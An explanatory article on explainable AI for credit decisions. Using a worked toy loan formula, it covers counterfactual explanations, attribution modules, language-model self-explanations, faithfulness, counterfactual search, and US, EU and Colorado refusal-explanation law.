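# AI systems that explain their own outputs: counterfactuals, explanation modules and the work they leave to people

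## What these systems do, and a loan refusal to work through

Explainable AI is the field of computer science in which researchers build tools to tell people why an AI system gave a particular output. People want these tools most when the output decides something for someone, such as whether a bank lends them money or an employer reads their job application. Some models are simple enough that anyone can see the reasons for an output by inspecting the model. Nobody can do this for most large models, so the explanation has to come from elsewhere. A program can search for a change to the input that would have changed the output, or separate software can analyse the finished model. If the model is a language model, which is trained on text to write text, a person can also ask it for an explanation. In each case, the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it.

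Even when a system is highly accurate, people still need to ask why it made a decision. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases from automated hiring. A hospital accepted only candidates with programming experience for jobs that consisted of typing patient data into a computer. Applicants for a clerk's post failed if they did not mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. The usual statistical checks for bias measure attributes listed in advance, such as gender or race, and nobody would have listed floor-buffing.

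### A model is a function

A trained model takes a list of inputs and returns an output. Weld and Bansal's *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer builds one. The developer chooses something to predict (their example is whether a pneumonia patient will soon die), the inputs to predict it from (age, a cough), and a family of mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm searches for the parameter values that give the least error on past cases. The trained model is the function with those values filled in, and the developer then tests it on cases held back from training.

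Here is a very small one, with invented numbers. A lender computes

score = −0.1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments

with income and debt in thousands, and approves the loan if the score is 0 or above. An applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. The score is −0.1 + 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the lender refuses.

A formula this simple needs no explainer. It serves as the example because a reader can check every explanation of it by hand.

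A neural network is a function in the same sense, only far larger. It passes the inputs through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, with a non-linear step between layers. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his book on interpretability, sees no chance of a person following them from input to prediction. Nothing need be secret here; the lender's engineers may have every weight on disk. The trouble is size, and the way the weights interact. In the formula a missed payment costs 0.8 whoever the applicant is. In a network the cost may depend on income, debt and everything else at once, so there is no single number to look up. (Sometimes access is a problem as well. Weld and Bansal mention models that a company offers as an online service, where the customer gets predictions and cannot inspect what produced them.)

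### Models that people can read, and a program that replayed its rules

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets a strict standard for a readable model. A person must be able to take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan formula easily meets this standard, as does a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. But Lipton argues that a linear formula with thousands of inputs or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. There is a serious case for building readable models on purpose, but Madsen and colleagues report that industry mostly uses opaque ones, including for loan assessment. Firms often lack the staff to design a custom readable model, and an off-the-shelf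 opaque one performs better than the basic readable ones they could build.

Early AI programs could answer "why?" because people had written the reasons into them. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, used rules obtained from experts, such as that a gram-negative, round organism is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. As it ran, it kept a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in *Methods for Generating Explanations* in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is using: the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs are already known, and if the infection did not start in hospital, then the organism probably belongs to a certain family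 of bacteria. A second WHY goes one goal up, to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. HOW shows how the program established a fact. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own history, WHY grew out of a debugging command. The same history notes that the program could display a rule but contained no information about why the rule was medically true.

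A neural network can also leave a record, and a more complete one, since a programmer can log every multiplication, but replaying it would help nobody. The MYCIN team built its rules from a library of 60 standard parts, each with a template for turning it into English. A network's weights come from a search for low error, so nobody wrote any of them to stand for a reason, and no template turns one into a sentence. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) also point out in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that the early programs left the hard questions to people. With MYCIN, the doctor looked through the microscope and typed in the stain. A learned model may do that step too, for which there was never a rule, directly from the image.

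### Three ways of answering "why?"

A *counterfactual explanation* states which changed inputs would have produced a different output. A program finds one by altering the input and rerunning the model until the decision flips, preferably with as small a change as it can find. Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people should receive such statements about automated decisions. The applicant here could be told, *if your income had been 42 instead of 30, the lender would have approved the loan.* The extra 12 thousand in income adds 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 and brings the score to exactly 0. Other counterfactuals are equally true. A debt of 6 instead of 12 also gives a score of 0, and a record with no missed payment gives 0.2. The formula does not determine which of these the applicant should hear.

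An *explanation module* is a separate program that queries or inspects an existing model and produces an explanation of it. The explanation is often a *feature attribution*, a number for each input showing how much it contributed. Many modules don't inspect the model's internals. As Molnar describes them, they alter a sample of data, collect the model's predictions on the altered data and summarise the results. A contribution is always relative to something, so the module needs a *reference group* to compare the applicant with. Suppose it uses borrowers who have never missed a payment, with an average income of 40 and an average debt of 8. Their average score is 1.1 and the applicant's is −0.6, so the module has to divide the gap of 1.7 among the inputs.

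| Input | Applicant | Reference group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5 |
| Debt | 12 | 8 | −0.10 × (12 − 8) = −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −0.8 × (1 − 0) = −0.8 |
| Total | | | −1.7 |

The module then ranks the missed payment as counting most against the applicant, followed by income and debt. If the reference group's income averaged 50, income would come first, at −1.0, even though the applicant and the formula would be the same.

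These two approaches overlap, since a program that searches for counterfactuals is also separate software that queries the model. But the search returns a different application that would have passed, while the attribution estimates how much each part of the actual application contributed to the refusal.

A *self-explanation* is a language model's account of its own output. The formula cannot write one, so suppose the lender has a language model apply the formula to the application, then asks it why the answer was no. The model might reply, "The debt is too high relative to the income, and there is a missed payment." This needs no search or second program, and the applicant can ask a follow-up question in ordinary words.

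Researchers disagree about how much such a reply is worth. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that it involves any real introspection, because the model generates the account by the same process as the answer and has no access to how that process went. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more hopeful. In their experiments, a model's account of its own answer helped other models predict its answers to slightly altered questions, and helped more than accounts written by outside models did. They take this as a sign that the model has some knowledge of itself that outsiders lack. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since an account can carry useful information without reporting what happened inside the model.

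### Post hoc, local and global

A *post hoc* explanation is produced after a model has been built or has made a decision, without changing the model. The attribution table is post hoc, but reading the 0.8 off the formula is not, because the formula is the model.

A language model's explanation fits this division less neatly. Reasons written after the answer are post hoc, but reasons written first become part of the text from which the model produces the answer, and may change it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that merely asking for an explanation can affect how accurate the predictions are. Madsen and colleagues treat models that output a prediction and an explanation together as a separate approach, neither post hoc nor readable by design.

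A *local* explanation covers one decision. The income of 42 is local because another refused applicant, with a score of −0.2, would need only 4 thousand more. A *global* explanation covers the model as a whole. In the formula, for example, one missed payment lowers every applicant's score by as much as 16 thousand of income raises it (0.8 ÷ 0.05). Global statements about learned models are usually averages over a set of data, and Molnar finds them most useful to developers who want to debug or improve a model. They can be quite wrong for a single person. If a missed payment led to refusal for every applicant on a low income and made no difference to anyone on a high one, the global figure would show a moderate effect that hardly any applicant experienced.

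### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the output, and *plausible* if it looks convincing to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two, although either can occur without the other. A rejected clerk who was told that the reason was floor-buffing would have received a faithful explanation but probably would not have believed it.

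As the opposite case, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that developers attach to a model and train on explanations written by people. The generator learns to write what a person would have written, so its output reads well, but nothing in the training ties that output to what the model did. They then imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

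People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model by looking at the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people could, they would already understand the model and would not need it explained. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove the model's output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and their results improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

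Outsiders can check a system's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, but the model gives different answers. Age therefore made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

The language model's reply about the loan can be checked in the same way, assuming the model did apply the formula. The reply gave debt in relation to income as a reason for the refusal. If both amounts are tripled, the ratio stays at 12 to 30. With income 90, debt 36 and still one missed payment, the score is −0.1 + 4.5 − 3.6 − 0.8 = 0, and the lender approves. So the ratio cannot have decided the case, and the formula contains only the two separate amounts. The part about the missed payment is correct, since without it the score would have been 0.2. A loan officer might well have accepted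 the whole sentence, because debt in relation to income sounds like something a lender would consider.

Jacovi and Goldberg would find it too crude to simply call that reply unfaithful. They regard strict faithfulness as close to unattainable, because an explanation approximates the model, and so loses information and will differ from it on some inputs. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful explanations are for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of input, so that users could know when an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

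## Settling the question: who is asking and what the law requires

The lender's explanation should depend on what the applicant wants to know, and asking "why" leaves much of that unclear.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He found that people who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. He calls what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". People often leave the foil unstated and expect the listener to guess it.

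Suppose a neighbour of the refused applicant got a loan with the same income of 30, a debt of 14 instead of 12 and no missed payments, which gives a score of −0.1 + 1.5 − 1.4 = 0. If the applicant asks "why me and not my neighbour?", the answer is the missed payment and not the debt, since the neighbour owes more. Now suppose the lender approved the same applicant last year, when the income and the missed payment were the same but the debt was only 6, which also gives a score of 0 (−0.1 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.8). If the applicant asks "why refuse me now, when you approved me last year?", the answer is the debt, since the missed payment was already counted last year. If the applicant only asks why the lender refused instead of approving, any of the three counterfactuals (an income of 42, a debt of 6 or a clean payment record) is an answer.

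Counterfactual searches and explanation modules have a built-in foil, the case that a decision is compared with. In a counterfactual search the foil is approval, and in an explanation module it is the reference group. The module in the loan example therefore answers a question like "why did I score lower than the average borrower who has never missed a payment?", which few applicants would think to ask. With a language model, applicants can at least specify the foil in their question, though the answer may be unreliable.

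Miller also found that people do not expect a full list of causes. They pick one or two from many, and their biases affect which ones. Statistics usually do not satisfy them either. An applicant who hears that people with a missed payment often fail to repay will still wonder why that is.

### What applicants, loan officers, auditors and developers need

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and learn what would have to change to get a different result later. They argued that counterfactuals could help with all three aims without anyone having to examine the model's inner workings. In the loan example, a single counterfactual doesn't achieve all three.

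Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error and the applicant actually paid on time. "With an income of 42, the lender would have approved the loan" is true, but it gives the applicant nothing to dispute. The applicant needs to know that the lender counted a missed payment, because correcting that one entry is enough to get the loan. If the record is right and the applicant wants a loan next year, the income figure is more useful, since the missed payment can't be undone. Neither statement helps the applicant much in understanding the decision, because neither shows how the three inputs count against one another. All three counterfactuals together would serve the applicant much better, and Wachter and colleagues saw value in offering several.

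A loan officer who sees the model's output before deciding must instead judge whether to follow it in this case. A ranking of the inputs can help. If the missed payment ranks first, and the officer knows that the applicant was in hospital that month, the officer has a reason to look again. A counterfactual about an income of 42 would not give the officer that reason.

Auditors look for patterns, such as a lender treating one group worse than another, which a single applicant's explanation can't reveal. They need outputs for many applicants, and preferably the chance to run the model themselves on pairs of applications that differ in one respect. Developers mostly need global explanations and access to the model's internals, so even a letter that served the applicant perfectly would be of little use to them.

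The law mainly requires answers for the applicant. The duties below all give something to the person the decision was about, although regulators and courts can sometimes demand more than that person can.

### The American refusal letter

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals. Regulation B contains the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, administers the regulation and publishes it with an official commentary.

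Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant what it has decided. If it refuses, which the regulation calls adverse action, it must notify the applicant in writing. It can include the specific reasons straight away, or it can tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. In the second case the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply. (Businesses with revenues above $1 million get reasons in writing only if they ask, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all this orally.)

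The reasons must be specific and include the principal reason or reasons for the refusal. The law expressly treats two answers as insufficient: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In the loan example, "your score was below 0" would be faithful, but it is true of every applicant the lender refuses, so it only restates the refusal. The applicant could not use it to find an error in the file or to work out what to do before applying again.

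The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the section, fills in what counts as a reason:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors in that system, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This holds even if the applicant will not see the connection. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.
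- The lender need not give any particular number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

In effect, this requires explanations to be faithful, but the regulation does not require them to be plausible. A lender may not replace the age of the car with a more plausible-sounding reason.

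The commentary also covers decisions that involve both a model and a person. If an application is refused at the model stage, the reasons must come from the model. If it passes that stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer decides, the reasons must come from both stages. When a lender uses a credit score from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose the main factors that lowered the score. Disclosing those factors does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the score and not the lender's decision.

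The duty sets a strict standard for accuracy but requires little explanation. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the loan example, a letter listing missed payments, income and debt would probably comply, even if it did not tell the applicant that the income was 12 thousand short or that a clean payment record would have been enough.

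A counterfactual, by contrast, gives a target but may leave out a principal reason. "The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 42" omits the missed payment, which the module in the example ranked first.

A counterfactual can even point to something that was never a reason for the refusal. Another applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and three missed payments. The score is −0.1 + 2.5 − 0.8 − 2.4 = −0.8. An income of 66 would raise it to 0, so the counterfactual "with an income of 66, the lender would have approved the loan" is correct. But this applicant earns more than the reference group's average of 40 and owes the group's average debt of 8. The three missed payments account for the refusal, and a letter that gave "income" as the reason would mislead. A lender therefore needs a way to rank the factors as well, and the commentary accepts several, including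 two comparisons with other applicants' average scores.

### Complex models and withdrawn guidance

Regulation B contains no exception for lenders who do not understand their own models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone even when their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a footnote, it warned lenders who rely on post hoc explanations that these only approximate the model. This matters because the rule concerns the factors "actually" scored, and an explanation module can rank a factor as most important when the model gave it little weight.

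A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with checklists. The CFPB publishes sample refusal letters with boxes for common reasons, and says a lender who uses them properly meets the duty. Under the circular, a lender may not tick the nearest box if the real reason is something else. The lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write the reason in.

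The Bureau also gave examples of reasons that are too vague. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of its pay. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. In both examples, the vague reason sounds more plausible than the specific one. An applicant who read "insufficient projected income" would accept it and never learn that the model had penalised them for their profession.

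In the same circular, the CFPB said the letters are meant to help prevent and expose discrimination, and to let people understand a refusal, improve their credit standing and correct lenders' mistakes. It cited a 1976 Senate report in support. These purposes are close to the ones Wachter and colleagues listed.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). The Bureau's new leadership wanted guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. The Bureau was also cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the old guidance justified keeping it. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", pending a review, but its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed both circulars in June 2026.

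On paper, the withdrawal changes little for a lender with an opaque model. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an American non-profit, argued in an article for lawyers that it left the statutes, regulations and official commentaries as they were. The NCLC also pointed out that the Bureau had not criticised any particular document's reasoning. That is slightly generous, because the Bureau did complain that much of its old guidance went beyond the statutes, although it did not single out these two circulars. The circulars never had the force of law, and the rule against ticking the nearest box comes from Regulation B's own commentary, which the 2023 circular quoted.

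The main losses are the worked examples about professions and shopping, the explicit warning about post hoc methods, and a regulator inclined to act on both. The CFPB announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, which leaves more enforcement to other federal agencies, the states and private lawsuits.

The Bureau then amended Regulation B itself, publishing a final rule on 22 April 2026. According to a legal summary in the National Law Review, the core changes concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage people from applying, and special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary lists no change to section 1002.9, and in August 2026 the Bureau was still publishing the commentary on refusal letters with the same requirements.

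The rule may still make the letters less useful to some recipients. It removed the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking factor because it disadvantaged one protected group more than others. Using such a factor now counts as discrimination under Regulation B only if the lender deliberately uses it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. A refused applicant can still learn that the lender considered, for example, length of residence, but has fewer grounds for objecting to it.

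### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Its preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The exceptions are wide, however. A company may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their own view and contest the decision.

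Article 15(1)(h) gives the same person a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely settled the question.

The first, *SCHUFA* (2023), was about who counts as having made the decision. A credit agency often computes the score, and a bank or shop then uses it to accept or refuse the customer. The agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank might not know how the score was produced. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract. A person can therefore turn to the agency, which has the model. But the ruling did not determine how much the agency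 has to tell them, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The CJEU ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but the authority responsible for enforcing this decision thought the agency had already provided enough. CK went back to court, and the court in Vienna asked the CJEU what she was entitled to.

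The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. However complex its model, the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data the mechanism used. The Court connected this to the right to contest the decision, since people cannot contest a decision whose reasons they do not understand.

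A company cannot meet this duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The weights of a neural network, or a log of every multiplication it performed, would therefore be insufficient, although they are complete and exact. Even the three-input loan formula would need a few sentences of explanation for someone who does not read formulas.

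The Court suggested that something very like a counterfactual might be enough. The Austrian court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to inform CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had the GDPR in mind when they proposed counterfactual explanations.

The Court offered the approach in this passage only as one possibility for a case about profiling, and it left the judgement to the national court. It also referred to variation in the data that the company took into account, which suggests more than a single change to a single input. In the loan example, "with an income of 42, the lender would have approved the loan" does not disclose that the lender also used debt and missed payments. All three counterfactuals together would disclose this and would seem to fit the ruling well, but each must be true of the model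 that made the decision.

CK had good reason to worry about that, because what the agency had told her did not match what had happened to her. An expert appointed by the Viennese court said she should get her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not adopt these recommendations, but it did say that the agency must explain the difference between the score it had reported to her and the actual profiling, if the Austrian court confirmed that there was one.

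The Court held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An official may therefore be able to check an explanation against the model when the applicant cannot. This gives the applicant some protection against a false explanation, though it doesn't make the explanation more informative to them.

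The GDPR gives companies one month to answer such requests, and they can extend this by two further months for complex ones.

Two newer EU laws overlap with these rights. One is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. It covers lenders who use automated processing of personal data to assess whether a consumer can repay. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give their own view, and ask for a review by a person. The directive applies even when a loan officer makes the final decision using an automated score, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive may well be more useful to a refused borrower, although the details depend on each country's legislation.

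Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, provides a further right. It covers high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation using it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The Act as passed in 2024 set the article's start date as 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since changed the timetable for high-risk systems, so applicants may not be able to rely on the article from that date.

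### Colorado

Colorado combines an American list of reasons with European-style rights to correct data and ask for human review. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people. The state's Department of Law adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026.

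According to the National Law Review (2026), companies must notify people that they use such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the company must provide further disclosures within 30 days. The person can ask to see the personal data used in the decision and have mistakes corrected. They can also ask for meaningful human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. A company that declines because of cost or feasibility must give specific evidence.

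Colorado's August 2026 proposal was more specific on some of these points. Mondaq's *What Colorado’s proposed AI rules demand of the model behind your loan* (2026), a commentary on that draft, describes a duty to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and a 45-day limit for answering requests about personal data. Under the draft, the human reviewer had to be independent, trained and able to reverse the decision, and could not use the automated system in the review.

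A lender can use its federal refusal letter to meet Colorado's disclosure requirements if the letter contains everything the state law requires. Lenders will presumably start with the list of principal reasons they already have to produce and add to it. A counterfactual could be a helpful addition but would not replace the list.

The law formally takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order restricts its enforcement while litigation continues. A refused applicant in Colorado may therefore have to rely on the federal letter for some time.

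### The duties side by side

The last column assumes that the counterfactual is true of the model and that the lender sends nothing else. Its entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and a court has addressed the question only for Article 15(1)(h).

| Duty | Recipient | Required content | Deadline | Would a counterfactual satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 (US) | Refused credit applicant | Specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors scored | 30 days from a completed application; if the letter only offers reasons, 30 days from a request made within 60 days | No. It can leave out a principal reason, or name a factor that was not one |
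| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | Person subject to a solely automated decision, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in concise and intelligible form | One month, with a possible extension of two | Possibly. A national court could accept it, more safely if it covers all the data that counted |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) (EU) | Same person, where the company relies on a contract or consent | Human intervention and a chance to give a view and contest the decision | One month to respond to a request, with the same extension | No. The duty is to provide a procedure, though a counterfactual may help the person use it |
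| Consumer Credit Directive (EU), from 20 November 2026 | Consumer whose creditworthiness the lender assessed with automated processing, on request | Clear explanation of the assessment, including logic and risks; review by a person | Depends on national law | In part. It shows what would have changed the result, but not the risks of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the article; the original start date of 2 August 2026 is no longer a safe guide | No. It does not describe the system's role |
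| Senate Bill 26-189 and rules (Colorado), from 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted | Person who receives an adverse decision | Disclosures about the decision (principal reasons, in the August draft); data access and correction; human review where commercially reasonable | 30 days for disclosures; 45 days for data requests in the August draft | Probably not, if the draft's requirement of principal reasons applies |

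## Computing a counterfactual explanation

One line of algebra gives the income of 42 for the loan formula. Nobody can solve a large neural network for income this way, so a program has to search by trying altered applications, and it needs a rule for ranking them.

### The search rule

Wachter and colleagues proposed a rule that many later methods build on. The program looks for the altered application x′ that minimises

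λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual application and f is the model, so f(x′) is the score the altered application x′ would get. The target y′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 0. The squared difference penalizes missing the target, and the distance d(x, x′) penalizes changing the application. The positive weight λ sets how much a miss counts relative to a change. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target.

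Suppose that only income may change, and that the distance is the change in income in units of 10 thousand.

| λ | Cost of no change (income 30) | Cost of income 42 | Cheapest income | Score at that income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 30 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 40 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 36 | 1.2 | 41.8 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 360 | 1.2 | 41.98 | −0.001 |

With λ = 1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the search leaves the application unchanged. With λ = 10, it moves to an income of 40, where the total is 1.1 (1.0 for the distance and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for the miss), slightly less than the 1.2 for an income of 42. Raising λ further shrinks the shortfall but never removes it.

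A lender who reported the result for λ = 100 would be telling the applicant something false, since an income of 41.8 still leads to a refusal. A counterfactual is *valid* if the altered input changes the model's output, so this one is invalid. Practical versions therefore set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.05 instead of 0, λ = 100 gives an income of 42.8 and a score of 0.04, which is valid. It is not *minimal*, however, because a smaller change, measured by the chosen distance, would also have changed the output.

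*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) replaced the squared difference with a penalty that falls to zero once the output is past the boundary by a fixed margin. The margin has to suit the model. With the paper's margin of 1 on the model's raw score, the penalty for the loan formula would reach zero only at an income of 62.

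The search works like training, except that the program holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the inputs. It calculates how a slight change in each input would affect the total loss (the gradient), shifts every input a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This works for neural networks, whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, but not for decision trees, whose outputs stay constant and then jump.

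Even with a network, the program can get stuck at an application that no small step improves, although a better one exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore started from several random points and kept the best result. The others can serve as additional counterfactuals. Calculating gradients requires access to the network's weights, so the phrase "without opening the black box" in their paper's title applies to the applicant but not to whoever runs the program.

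### Measuring how large a change is

To compare the applicant's three counterfactuals, the program has to put missed payments, and income and debt in thousands, on one scale. Suppose it divides the change in missed payments by 1, the change in income by 10 and the change in debt by 4. The third column uses 8 instead of 4 for debt.

| Change | Distance with debt scale 4 | Distance with debt scale 8 |
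|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Income 42 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Debt 6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The nearest counterfactual is the clean payment record when the debt scale is 4 and the lower debt when it is 8. The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, so whoever sets the scales determines which explanation the applicant gets. Nothing about lending establishes how much debt equals one missed payment. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats the choice of scales as a key difficulty of counterfactual explanation, because the numerical scales of different inputs rarely correspond in any meaningful way.

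Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating the scales from the data, as a sensible starting point that people should refine for each task. Their scale is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For example, if five applicants have incomes, in thousands, of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 200, the median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 160, and the median of those distances is 10. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would be about 67 because of the one rich applicant, and an extra 12 thousand would then count as a very small change. But if most applicants have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is 0. The program can't divide by 0, so somebody has to choose a different number.

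Adding up the scaled changes, as Wachter and colleagues did, also favours counterfactuals that alter few inputs. If the missed payment has to stay, the smallest sum is 1.2, from raising income to 42 and leaving debt alone. Minimising straight-line (Euclidean) distance would instead change both inputs, to an income of about 37.3 and a debt of about 9.7. Changing only income is easier to explain, although some applicants might find the combined change easier to achieve.

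### Law students and diabetes risk

Wachter and colleagues tried their search on records of American law students. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. Then they searched for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average predicted grade.

The first results gave impossible values for race, including fractions and negative numbers. The data recorded race as 0 for "white" and 1 for "black", but the program treated it like any other number. The same problem can occur in the loan example. If missed payments may take any value, the nearest counterfactual (with a debt scale of 4) has a quarter of a missed payment, at a distance of 0.75.

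The researchers restricted race to 0 or 1 but had not yet scaled the distance. One point of grade average therefore counted the same as one point on the LSAT, where scores differ by tens of points, and the search produced impossible grade averages. Scaling the distance corrected this. With the median-based version, none of the five counterfactuals changed the grade average. For one student with an LSAT score of 28, the counterfactual changed the score to 33.5 and the student's race to "white".

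The counterfactuals for both black students changed their race, while those for the three white students did not. If a counterfactual changes a student's race, the prediction for that student depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the inputs that mattered. A white student who saw only their own counterfactual, which mentioned only the LSAT, could have wrongly concluded that the network ignored race.

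For their other experiment, they trained a similar network to estimate the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They looked for input values that would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5, keeping every input within the range of the training data. A program turned each result into a sentence. According to one, a woman would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. Another combined an insulin level with a glucose concentration.

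These sentences are short and easy to read, but the search assumes that insulin and glucose can change independently. Wachter and colleagues defended this assumption for people checking their records for mistakes, since a typing error in one entry does not change the others. The assumption is harder to defend when the reader takes the sentence as medical advice.

### The kinship with adversarial examples

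Researchers were already running almost the same search to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. For example, changes too faint to see can make a network assign a photograph to an entirely different class. DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its classification. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

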